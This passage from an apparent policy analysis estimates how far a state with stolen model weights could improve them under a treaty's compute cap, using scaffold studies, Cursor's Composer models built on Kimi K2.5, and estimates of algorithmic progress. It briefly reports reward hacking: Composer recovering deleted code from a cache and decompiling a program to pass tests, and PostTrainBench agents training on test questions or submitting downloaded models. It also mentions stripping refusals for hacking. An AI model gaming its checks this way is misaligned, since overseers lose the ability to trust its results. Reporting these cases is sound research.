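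No scaffold was best for every model and test. Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold for programming, gave Kimi K2.7 its worst score on software repairs and MiniMax M3 its best on long texts. A thief without the owner's scaffold would have to try different ones to find the best for the stolen model, which would take some time but no training compute.

For frontier models, the evidence is mixed. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no significant difference in this length between the owners' specialised scaffolds and METR's usual general-purpose ones, for either Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three scaffolds on research questions that need web searches and files. The gap between the best and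 worst scaffolds was 4 to 6 points for GPT-5.5 but reached 28 for Claude Opus 4.7. The baseline scaffold had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of the 28-point gap.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results didn't support this. Scores over time on SWE-bench, a test of repairing public software, fit the prediction better. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives about 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold and 62% in the best public one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives a range of only 73% to 78% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. But scores had less room to vary by then, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) still cites differences of up to 11 to 15 points on a version of the test.

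An analyst who has a source model's score from a good scaffold should probably add only a few points for a better one. If the scaffold was poor or unfamiliar, a good one could raise the score by tens of points.

### Why the thief seldom gets ahead of the owner

The owner can also build scaffolds, and can copy anything that outsiders publish. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% on Terminal-Bench in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Anthropic reported a score of 65.4%. With the automatically designed scaffold in *Meta-Harness*, the model scored 76.4%, 11 points above Anthropic's reported result. A thief could have used that scaffold, but so could any Anthropic customer.

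The thief should also be able to make up for most of the tools and scaffolds it didn't steal. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) examines 72 cases in which strong models built scaffolds for weaker ones. The most common techniques were mundane, such as making sure software could read the answer and asking for step-by-step reasoning. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) recommends using a good frontier model to design scaffolds, which a thief could do with a stolen frontier model.

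Gundlach and colleagues are less sure that the scaffold is easy to replace. An owner can train its model inside its own scaffold and adjust the two to each other, and the stolen weights would then do worse in any other scaffold. They observe that Claude models do exceptionally well in Claude Code on one test of reproducing scientific results, but they can't show that joint training is the reason. *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites a similar finding for other proprietary models. METR's results suggest that the effect is small, at least for long software tasks. Scaffolds can also leak, as Claude Code did in March 2026.

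A scaffold is more likely to put the thief ahead in subjects the owner avoids. OpenAI's filters blocked GPT-5.4 on five tasks in an ordinary programming benchmark, and they would presumably block much more of a hacking campaign. A state that removed the refusals and added hacking tools could get results that no customer can. The owner may have measured the same ability internally, as OpenAI did with its helpful-only models, so the ability could be new only to attackers.

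Private data is another exception. A state can let the model search classified reports, intercepted messages or unpublished experiments without using any training compute. The benefit depends on what the files contain. Davidson and colleagues estimated that looking up related text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 43 on one dataset, but almost none on two others. The state may also have tools it doesn't share with companies, such as military test ranges or software for exploiting secret security flaws. With such data or tools, the system could do things that the owner's product can't, even if the stolen weights had not improved.

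### Training the model inside its scaffold

A state can also use reinforcement learning to teach the model to work with its scaffold. Cursor trained Composer 2 in the same scaffold that its customers use. On long tasks, the model writes a summary of its progress and continues from that summary. The algorithm applies the final score to everything the model wrote, including the summaries, so the model learns to write useful summaries that keep important details. Cursor found that these summaries consistently led to fewer errors than summaries produced with a separate prompt, and used far fewer tokens. In Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Ho and Denain expect developers to train teams of agents together in the same way instead of relying on elaborate prompts.

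This kind of training does count toward the treaty's limits, and a complicated scaffold uses much more compute per attempt. With 10^23 FLOP, a model with 300 billion active parameters could train on about 830,000 attempts if a single agent wrote 50,000 tokens in each. If each attempt needed a team of eight such agents, that number would fall to about 104,000.

Multiplying the separate gains from training and a scaffold can overstate their combined effect. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of tasks, and either one alone would raise this to 60%. Multiplying the two 1.5-fold improvements gives 90%. But the model with both would solve only 60% of the tasks if they fix the same failures, and 80% if they fix entirely different ones. It could exceed 80% only if the training and the scaffold made each other more effective, for example if the model had to learn to use a tool before the tool helped.

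The gains from scaffolds and reinforcement learning probably overlap, because both make models more reliable on tasks they can already sometimes do. On a legal test, Kim and colleagues' optimised scaffold raised a small OpenAI model's success rate by 25 percentage points. About 21 of those points came from tasks that the model had already solved at least once in 64 attempts with the old scaffold. The gains from repeated attempts overlap with those from training in the same way. If training raises the success rate on a task from 20% to 50% with one attempt, it adds 30 points. With eight attempts and a reliable way to pick the best, the same training raises the success rate from 83% to 99.6%, which is only 16 points.

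But the overlap isn't complete. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes training models to reproduce the results of a scaffolded model without the scaffold. Models the same size as the scaffolded model never matched it, although larger models and longer reasoning narrowed or closed the gap. Training also can't replace a search that finds a document the model has never seen.

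Ideally, an analyst would test the trained model in the scaffold that the state is likely to use. If the analyst knows only the separate gains, the larger of the two is a reasonable low estimate of the combined gain, and their sum is a reasonable high estimate. In the example, this gives a range of 60% to 80%.

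## Comparing with models built on other developers' open weights

A company that downloads another developer's published weights and trains them further does much of what a thief would do with stolen weights. The best public example is Cursor, which turned an open-weight Chinese model into a programming model nearly as good as the leading American ones of the time. But Cursor probably used more than a hundred times as much compute as the post-training cap would allow. Projects small enough to fit under the cap have mostly improved a model in one subject.

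### How close the parallel is

A company that builds on another developer's open weights starts from much the same position as a thief, without the staff who produced the weights, their training environments or most of their data. It has to work out what the model lacks, build its own tasks and scoring programs, and find settings that improve the model without damaging it. Unlike a thief, it usually publishes its results, which show the combined effect of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the scaffold, so an analyst doesn't have to guess how much the separate gains overlap.

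The company's position is easier than a thief's in several ways. Moonshot published a technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), on the model that Cursor used, so Cursor didn't have to reconstruct the design. Cursor could also choose which model to start from, while a thief has to take whichever one it can reach. Cursor compared Kimi K2.5 with GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 on coding knowledge, keeping track of many edits to one file, and predicting Cursor's own code.

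Cursor also had the owner's permission and a commercial supplier. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Fireworks generated the attempts for reinforcement learning. A state would have to build that service itself or trust an outside company with the stolen weights.

Cursor's customers give it another advantage, which a state would find harder to replace. Cursor sells software to programmers, and its *Composer* page describes releasing new versions of the model several times a day and using customers' interactions with them as a reward. A state could ask its own programmers or hackers to do something similar, but on a much smaller scale. Money was also the only limit on how many chips Cursor could use.

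Some differences could instead favour the thief. Cursor wanted a fast, cheap product, so it penalised the model for long answers and unnecessary steps. A state that cared only about ability might get a more capable model from the same training. A thief might also start from a much stronger model than any that developers have published, though methods that worked on other models would improve a stronger one less. Published successes are also a biased sample, since a company whose further training fails has little reason to announce it.

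### What Cursor did to Kimi K2.5

Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning Kimi. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company, which then confirmed that it had built on Kimi. So even very heavy further training may leave traces of a model's origin. But outsiders found these traces in a public product, and they couldn't look for them in a model that a state kept secret.

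Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor first continued pre-training it on text that was mostly code. It spent most of the compute on passages of up to 32,000 tokens, then extended the length to 256,000 and finished with a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

Cursor tested whether continued pre-training helps later reinforcement learning. It gave three versions of a smaller Qwen coding model different amounts of continued pre-training, then the same fine-tuning data and an identical reinforcement learning run. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after a fixed number of steps, though the experiment covered only one small model. OpenAI didn't try continued pre-training in its worst-case test of gpt-oss, so the small gains it found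 in hacking may understate what continued pre-training and reinforcement learning can do together.

Cursor then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in copies of real Cursor sessions. It used each task once and chose harder ones more often as training went on. Every attempt ran on its own virtual computer with a full set of programming tools, and Cursor's system could manage hundreds of thousands of these at once. A state copying this approach would need many ordinary servers as well as AI chips. The treaty's FLOP limits wouldn't cover those servers, but the state would still have to buy, power and house them.

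The table compares the result with Kimi K2.5 and two leading American models. Where there are two figures, the first comes from Cursor's scaffold and the second from the model's developer. The exception is Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, where the first figure comes from a public leaderboard for Claude Code.

| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0% | 47.3% / 50.8% | 65.1% / 73.0% |
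| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 58.0% / 65.4% | 75.8% / 77.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 66.5% / 75.1% | 76.8% |

The extra training raised Kimi K2.5's score by 25.3 points on CursorBench and 10.9 on Terminal-Bench, using Moonshot's figure for the original. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests repairing public software in several programming languages, the gain is only 0.7 points. Cursor scored the original model 7.9 points lower on this test than Moonshot did. Measured from Cursor's score, the gain would be 8.6 points, but most of it would only bring the model back to the score Moonshot reported. The extra training may have taught Kimi to work well in Cursor's scaffold without making it much better at this kind of repair.

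Cursor wrote CursorBench using tasks from its own engineers' work. The requests are short and vague, with a median of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public tests. The solutions change a median of 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the public tests. These tasks are probably closer to ordinary programming, and they are less likely to have leaked into other companies' training data.

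But Cursor also trained Composer 2 on similar work with the same tools, and Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had no such training. The 25-point gain is therefore a poor measure of general programming ability, but a better guide to how far a state could fit a model to its own work if it could collect enough suitable tasks.

Cursor's starting checkpoint is also unclear. Cursor calls Kimi K2.5 a "base model", which could mean either a checkpoint without reinforcement learning or just the model Cursor built on. The table compares Cursor's model with Moonshot's finished model. If Cursor started from an earlier checkpoint, some of its compute went into reproducing the gains from Moonshot's post-training.

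During reinforcement learning, Composer 2's best result from several attempts at a task improved along with its average result. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, suggests that the model was learning new ways to solve problems. Smaller experiments cast doubt on whether reinforcement learning does this. The improvement is weaker evidence of such learning if Cursor compared only a few attempts at each task.

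### How much compute Cursor added

Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, eWeek reports. To turn that into FLOP, one needs the compute used for Kimi K2.5. Moonshot trained its predecessor, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens, and then made K2.5 by training it on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. By the usual rule, that comes to

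6 × 32 billion × 30.5 trillion ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP

If this was a quarter of the total, Cursor added three times as much, or about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 180 times the post-training cap and 1,800 times the level at which a state would have to declare a run.

Cursor says it contributed 85% of the compute for the next version, Composer 2.5, which uses the same Kimi checkpoint. By the same method, Cursor added 0.85 / 0.15 = 5.7 times the base model's compute, or about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 340 times the cap.

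These estimates depend on what Cursor meant by "compute". If it was comparing chip-hours, the FLOP would be lower, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. If Cursor achieved only a sixth of Moonshot's utilisation, it would have added about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for Composer 2, still 30 times the cap. Leaving out the second half of Kimi K2.5's pre-training would halve the original estimate to 90 times the cap. Composer 2 would be within the cap only if the estimate contained several large errors in the same direction.

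A state with 16 H100s at 20% utilisation would need about 180 years to add 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need three and a half months at 20% utilisation, 14 months at 5%, or nearly six years at 1%. Copying Cursor's project is therefore realistic for a state with a large secret site, but not for one that relies on a cluster small enough to be legal.

Dividing Cursor's 25.3-point gain evenly across its training compute gives 0.14 points for each 10^23 FLOP. A state would surely gain more than that from its first 10^23 FLOP, because early training usually helps more than late training. In Cursor's continued pre-training, for example, prediction error fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the compute. 10^23 FLOP is also a substantial amount for a model with 32 billion active parameters, enough for about 520 billion tokens of continued pre-training.

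However, Cursor found that scores rose steadily throughout reinforcement learning, so the later compute also helped. Without scores from a version that stopped at 10^23 FLOP, we can say only that a state using that much compute could plausibly gain several points on a test like CursorBench, and perhaps much more if it started from a checkpoint with little coding practice.

### What the second attempt added

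*Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that Cursor's model began to get most of its training tasks right during reinforcement learning. A thief with a final checkpoint would face this problem from the start. Cursor responded by selecting and creating harder tasks throughout the run, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2.

For one kind of task, an AI agent removed a feature from a working program without breaking the rest, and the model had to rebuild the feature. Existing tests for the feature provided the score. The model found ways around some of these tasks. In one case, it recovered a deleted piece of code from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled a Java program to reconstruct the missing part. Cursor caught these workarounds with automated monitoring. A state would need similar checks, which would take staff time as well as compute.

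Cursor also found a way to correct individual mistakes in very long attempts. If the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, for instance, Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake and recorded how this changed the model's probabilities. It then trained the model to produce the improved probabilities without the reminder. This would suit a thief whose stolen model was already the best in the world, since the model learns from its own responses to hints and doesn't need a stronger model to learn from.

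| Model | CursorBench 3.1 | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 52.2% | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | 69.3% | 79.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.8% | 69.4% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.3% | 82.7% | 77.8% |

Composer 2's CursorBench score is lower here than before because Cursor had made the test harder. The model improved on all three tests, including the one where scores had previously barely changed. Cursor used nearly twice as much added compute as for Composer 2, but it also changed its tasks and methods, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the compute.

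*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports similar results from an outside testing company, Artificial Analysis, whose coding index combines three tests. Composer 2.5 scored 63, compared with 67 for Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5 at their highest settings, with each model running in its own company's scaffold. So Cursor had nearly caught up with the leaders in programming by adding several times the compute used to train its starting model.

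### How soon other models overtook it

Cursor has kept testing new models and making CursorBench harder. Scores in different columns of this table aren't comparable because the tasks changed.

| Model | Version 3.1, early July 2026 | Version 3.2, late July 2026 | Version 4.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring model | 72.9% (Claude Fable 5) | 70.5% (Claude Fable 5) | 57.8% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
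| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | 56.1% | 27.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, highest setting | 61.2% | 61.5% | 34.1% |
| Moonshot's best listed model | 52.7% (Kimi K2.7 Code) | 60.8% (Kimi K3) | not listed |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.9% | not listed | not listed |

Composer 2.5 was already nearly ten points behind the leader in Cursor's early July results. In the late July results, Kimi K3 was also ahead of it, by 4.7 points. By November, the best models scored about twice as high as Composer 2.5, and several open-weight models on Cursor's list scored well above it, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 47.7%.

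The comparison with Sonnet 5 is the most revealing because both models kept the same names while the tasks changed. Composer 2.5 was 2 points ahead on version 3.1. It was 5.4 points behind after Cursor added tests of following instructions and using advanced tools, and 6.4 points behind on the longer tasks of version 4.0. Cursor warns that small differences may be noise, but Composer 2.5 also declined relative to GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7 Code between the first two versions. Some of its gain seems to have been specific to the kinds of programming task Cursor trained it for.

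Moonshot kept improving its own models while someone else adapted an old one. On version 3.1 of the benchmark, Kimi K2.5 scored 31.9% and Composer 2, which was adapted from it, scored 52.2%. Moonshot's own Kimi K2.7 Code scored 52.7%, and Moonshot then released Kimi K3, a much larger model. An ordinary thief would also be competing with an owner that keeps improving its models, and might have to steal again within months to keep up.

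Composer 2.5 fell behind quickly, but that is reassuring only without a treaty, because a treaty could have prevented Moonshot from training Kimi K3. Under a treaty, the thief's difficulty would be getting the compute to build something like Composer 2.5.

When Cursor launched Composer 2.5, it was already training a significantly larger model from scratch with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. If the estimates for Composer 2.5 are right, that is about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the July launch of Grok 4.5, which the two companies trained together. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that Composer 2.5 was a coding specialist, while Grok 4.5 was also trained on scientific problems, research papers and other professional work.

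Grok 4.5 scored 66.7% on CursorBench 3.2, more than ten points above Composer 2.5. That score is probably too high, because Grok 4.5's training data accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's code. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that the companies then used a still larger base model and a longer reinforcement learning run than for Grok 4.6, and that the score on CursorBench 4.0 rose from 40.4% to 46.3%.

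Cursor's switch to a bigger model doesn't show that it had got all it could from Kimi K2.5. Composer 2.5 was still an improvement on Composer 2, and Cursor had commercial reasons to switch, including a wish to sell models for work other than programming. SpaceX, which completed its purchase of Cursor in August, also gave it access to far more chips (Cursor 2026). Still, Cursor chose to put its additional compute into a bigger model, an option that a state under a treaty wouldn't have, since it would have to keep working with the model it stole.

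### Smaller projects

Most models built on open weights use far less compute than Composer. The next table adds four projects with results relevant to fine-tuning, scoring or reinforcement learning. The forecasting figures are rough estimates that assume 16 attempts per question, with 10,000 tokens per attempt. The estimates for the other small runs assume 1 to 5% utilisation.

| Model | Starting point | Added FLOP | Below 10^22? | Below 10^23? | Gain | Known losses |
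|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster based on gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | about 7 × 10^19 | yes | yes | Forecast slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro | none reported |
| Turtel and colleagues' forecaster | 14-billion-parameter open model | about 2 × 10^21 | yes | yes | Error score fell from 0.215 to 0.190, partly through averaging | Overconfidence, or gibberish with another version of the algorithm |
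| ProRL | 1.5-billion-parameter model that had imitated DeepSeek-R1 | 0.6–2.9 × 10^21 | yes | yes | 11.4 points in competition mathematics with one attempt | 2.1 points behind the original with 128 attempts |
| ether0 | Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model | 1.3–6.6 × 10^21 in the final phase | probably | yes | Beat leading general models on open-ended chemistry tasks | Could no longer hold an ordinary conversation |
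| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | about 1.8 × 10^25 | no | no | 25.3 points on CursorBench, 10.9 on Terminal-Bench, 0.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual | none reported; no scores outside programming |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | about 3.4 × 10^25 | no | no | 18.5 points on Terminal-Bench, 6.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual | none reported; no scores outside programming |

The small projects show that 10^22 FLOP can be enough to beat much stronger general models at a task those models haven't specialised in. That should worry a treaty's designers if the subject is dangerous and a state can score the answers. But all four models are small by frontier standards, and the same training would take more compute on a larger model. The compute figures also leave out the experiments that came before each final run.

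None of the six cases shows general improvement. Composer 2.5 comes closest because it improved at several kinds of programming, but Cursor hasn't published its scores in subjects such as medicine or law. ether0 became much more useful to chemists but less useful to almost everyone else. A state that specialized a stolen model this way could still use the original weights for other work.

Some of the gains also depended on a stronger model. ProRL's starting model had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so reinforcement learning didn't have to produce that behavior from scratch. A thief who already has the strongest model would have no better one to imitate.

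Composer may have had this kind of help too. Cursor sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models long before it made its own, and its data for Grok 4.5 included records of programmers working with AI agents. If Composer's training data included similar records, Kimi could have learned from the work of stronger models. Cursor hasn't disclosed enough about that data to show whether this happened. If it did, Composer would be a less encouraging precedent for someone who has stolen the strongest model available, since that model would have no stronger one to learn from.

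The hardest test is to improve a model on a task that its owner had already trained it heavily to do. SWE-bench Multilingual is probably the closest example, because Moonshot had trained Kimi K2.5 for coding and reported a score close to those of the leading American models. Composer 2 made almost no improvement on that score. Composer 2.5 exceeded it by 6.8 points, but only after Cursor had added more than five times the compute that Moonshot had used for pre-training.

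A thief would need far more compute to match Composer 2.5's ratio on a larger model. If the owner had used 10^26 FLOP, the thief would need 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 5,000 times the post-training cap. Better methods might greatly reduce the requirement, but none of these cases shows an outside team using 10^23 FLOP or less to beat a frontier model at something its owner had already worked hard on.

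## Allowing for better methods and for AI that does the research

A treaty's limit on compute stays the same, while developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of compute. A state with stolen weights could use those methods, and could also use the stolen model to find more. In a few years, 10^23 FLOP may therefore achieve more than past training runs suggest.

### How a fixed cap loosens

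Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a run of C operations achieves what would have taken

C × g^t

operations at the start. If the fall is threefold, 10^23 FLOP does after three years what 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP did at the beginning. The table repeats the calculation for slower and faster rates. Its last column uses the estimate of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the training that Cursor added to make Composer 2.

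| Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10^23 FLOP is worth after three years | Time until 10^22 FLOP does what 10^23 did | Time until 10^23 FLOP does what Cursor's training did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 × 10^23 | 3.3 years | 7.5 years |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years | 4.7 years |
| 10-fold | 10^26 | 1 year | 2.3 years |
| 20-fold | 8 × 10^26 | 9 months | 1.7 years |

At the threefold rate, in about two years a gain that takes 10^23 FLOP today would fit under the level at which a run must be declared. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds, and ever smaller clusters would be enough for a dangerous run. If a single consumer chip became enough, limits on compute would probably stop working altogether.

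MIRI expected its draft treaty to take one to two years to come into force. If methods improve threefold a year, the cap would in effect be three to nine times as loose on its first day as when the drafters chose it. The draft's restrictions on research might slow progress after that, but a state already hiding one violation would probably be willing to hide prohibited research too.

### How fast methods improve

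The best-known estimate of the rate at which methods improve is threefold a year. Anson Ho and colleagues calculated it in 2024 for pre-training, using models from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* notes that better methods had contributed less to models' performance over the previous decade than growth in compute had.

Several newer estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess is tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold or 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, depending on how the data are combined, with a forecast of about 20-fold for the following year.

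In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found slower progress among 809 models. Methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score on a broad knowledge test by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.4 per year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the falling price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, to estimate a gain of about threefold a year.

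All these estimates are fragile because few developers publish their training compute. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from this pair alone would imply 240-million-fold progress a year.

None of these figures measures how fast the compute needed for a given post-training gain is falling, which is what a thief most needs to know. Epoch AI thinks there isn't enough public data to work this out. Anthropic gave a figure of threefold a year in its safety policy, but described it as informal and gave no reasoning for it.

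The best measurement covers a single jump, the tenfold compute-equivalent gain from early reasoning models. Any recent final checkpoint already includes that gain. Epoch AI attributes it about equally to the training and the longer answers, which would make each worth roughly a factor of three.

Individual methods can improve much faster. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a method that took 1.8 H100-hours to match one that took over 2,000. But the older method was easy to beat because it used reinforcement learning on diffusion models, an unusual kind of language model for which nobody has yet made reinforcement learning efficient.

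Frontier developers are using more and more compute for post-training. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, warns that this is making complete frontier post-training less accessible. This is consistent with the falling estimates, because the compute needed for a given gain can fall while developers use more to reach the next one.

The estimates that show the fastest progress may be the least relevant to a thief. They measure how little compute developers need to match an ability that someone else has already reached, often by training on a stronger model's answers. Catching up in this way doesn't help a state that has already stolen the strongest model. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the leading models' performance to training compute, and find that better methods mattered more for smaller models. However, their data end in March 2025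 and their compute figures leave out reinforcement learning.

A cap that stops training runs from growing also holds back the gains from better methods if most of those gains come from a few changes that help more in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the advantage is over 20,000-fold.

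The extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, though, and applies only to pre-training. Ho thinks better data has been important too, partly because models kept improving in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. A state could use better data and training tasks without making its runs larger.

### What it costs to find a method

Besides the final training run, developers pay for many trial runs, synthetic data and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate 22.6% and 12.3%, over periods mostly in 2025. Total spending on research compute was therefore about 10 times the cost of the final runs at OpenAI, 4 times at MiniMax and 8 times at Z.ai.

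These ratios compare spending, and so roughly chip time. The ratios for FLOP are probably lower, because chips sit idle more during experiments. But chip time is the main limit for a small hidden site. A final run of 10^22 FLOP of reinforcement learning would take 16 H100s five months to two years. The whole project would then take about 2 to 9 years with MiniMax's ratio and 4 to 21 years with OpenAI's.

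A state could probably do better than that, because it needs only one method that works, while the companies were developing several products and exploring ideas for later models. It can also copy others by reading papers, hearing rumours, studying how a competitor's model behaves, or simply learning that something is possible.

If copying saves a lot of experiments, companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share of their research spending on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't. Even MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, which is a lower bound because its research spending still includes work on those models.

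Post-training may be especially hard to copy. Lambert says the open literature on it has "a lot of empty space". Although DeepSeek had already published its method for R1, the Allen Institute for AI still used over 90% of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning compute for development.

### Using the stolen model as a researcher

If a state lacks experienced AI researchers, the stolen model may partly substitute for them. It could write and debug training software, turn working programs into scored tasks as Cursor's agents did, and choose which experiments to run.

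*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) gave coding agents ten hours on one H100, enough for at most 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP, to raise a small base model's score on a test. The agents had to find their own data and write their own training code. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5's first training job hit a time limit after nearly six hours. The agent cut the data to a tenth, tried again, and eventually raised the model's score on a coding test from zero to 37%.

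The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score across seven tests from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own post-trained versions of the models scored 51.1%. Much of the agent's gain may have come from teaching the models the expected format, since the base models scored 18.1% with a few examples in their prompts.

Agents did much better on some narrow targets. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of using software functions, while Google's own post-trained version scored 67%. Some agents cheated, for instance by training on the test questions or by submitting a finished model they had downloaded.

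*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested newer models on the harder job of deciding what to try. Each of its eight tasks is an open-ended problem in AI research, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model, with a limit of 40 hours on one H100. The model describes an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent carries it out, and the model uses the result to plan the next one. Twenty-four experts also worked under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt on each task was the baseline. If the expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient.

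Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so a model stolen in late 2026 would be far better at research than one stolen a year earlier. Recent models have mostly become faster at reaching good results. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months.

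TasteVal doesn't measure whether a model can choose a problem worth working on. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write research proposals from papers available in 2025 and compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. The test is harsh because it counts a good idea as a miss if nobody published it.

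TasteVal also leaves out large runs and experiments on many chips at once, and its tasks can be scored quickly and accurately. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of experts who could see it. Four tasks are too few to be confident about the size of that drop. None of 540 final submissions from the models contained a component that was new to the literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either.

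The 2.3-fold gain would apply to the state's experiments but not to its final run. If the final run takes 10% of a project's chip time, the project would still need

0.9 / 2.3 + 0.1 = 49%

of the original chip time. Even a model that needed no experiments at all could cut the total only tenfold. A state could save more if its own researchers were weaker than the experts in TasteVal, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

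Running the model would use up some of this saving. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, the H100 accounted for at most $100 of the $282 per attempt, and nearly all the rest went to running the AI agents. Some of that was the seller's profit, but on a 16-chip cluster, running the model could easily take as much chip time as its experiments.

### Whether the gains could feed on themselves

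A better model may do better research, which could produce a better model still. How far this goes depends on how quickly the gains shrink. Suppose the first round makes research 20% more productive. If every later round adds another 20%, research is about six times as productive after ten rounds. If each later round's percentage gain is half the previous one's, the total gain never exceeds about 46%.

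Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress. In its simulations, the trend raised the chance, from 51% to 88%, that improvements in research judgement alone would make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that models get better at choosing problems as fast as at designing experiments, and that results from one chip carry over to frontier research. In a second forecasting model, progress could sustain itself if AI ran the whole laboratory, but not if a third of research spending still went to people and more than about 30% went to experiments.

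*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Even full automation might not cause runaway progress. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that millions of automated researchers would still have to divide up their work and combine the results, which could limit how much adding researchers helps.

Compute is probably the bigger obstacle for a thief. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes University of Chicago research that found the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains why. If a method always saves the same share of compute, one small test is enough to measure the saving. But a method might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2 in a small run and 1,000 in a very large one, and researchers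 can discover that only by testing it at many sizes. Other methods look good in small tests but fail in large ones.

A state with 16 chips could try many ideas on small models but would struggle to confirm that they work on the stolen one. For a model with 300 billion active parameters, ten trial runs of 8,000 long attempts each would use nearly all of 10^22 FLOP.

Any self-reinforcing gain would also be uneven, because programming is far easier to score than national strategy. The model might become a much better AI researcher but improve little at the tasks the state wanted it for.

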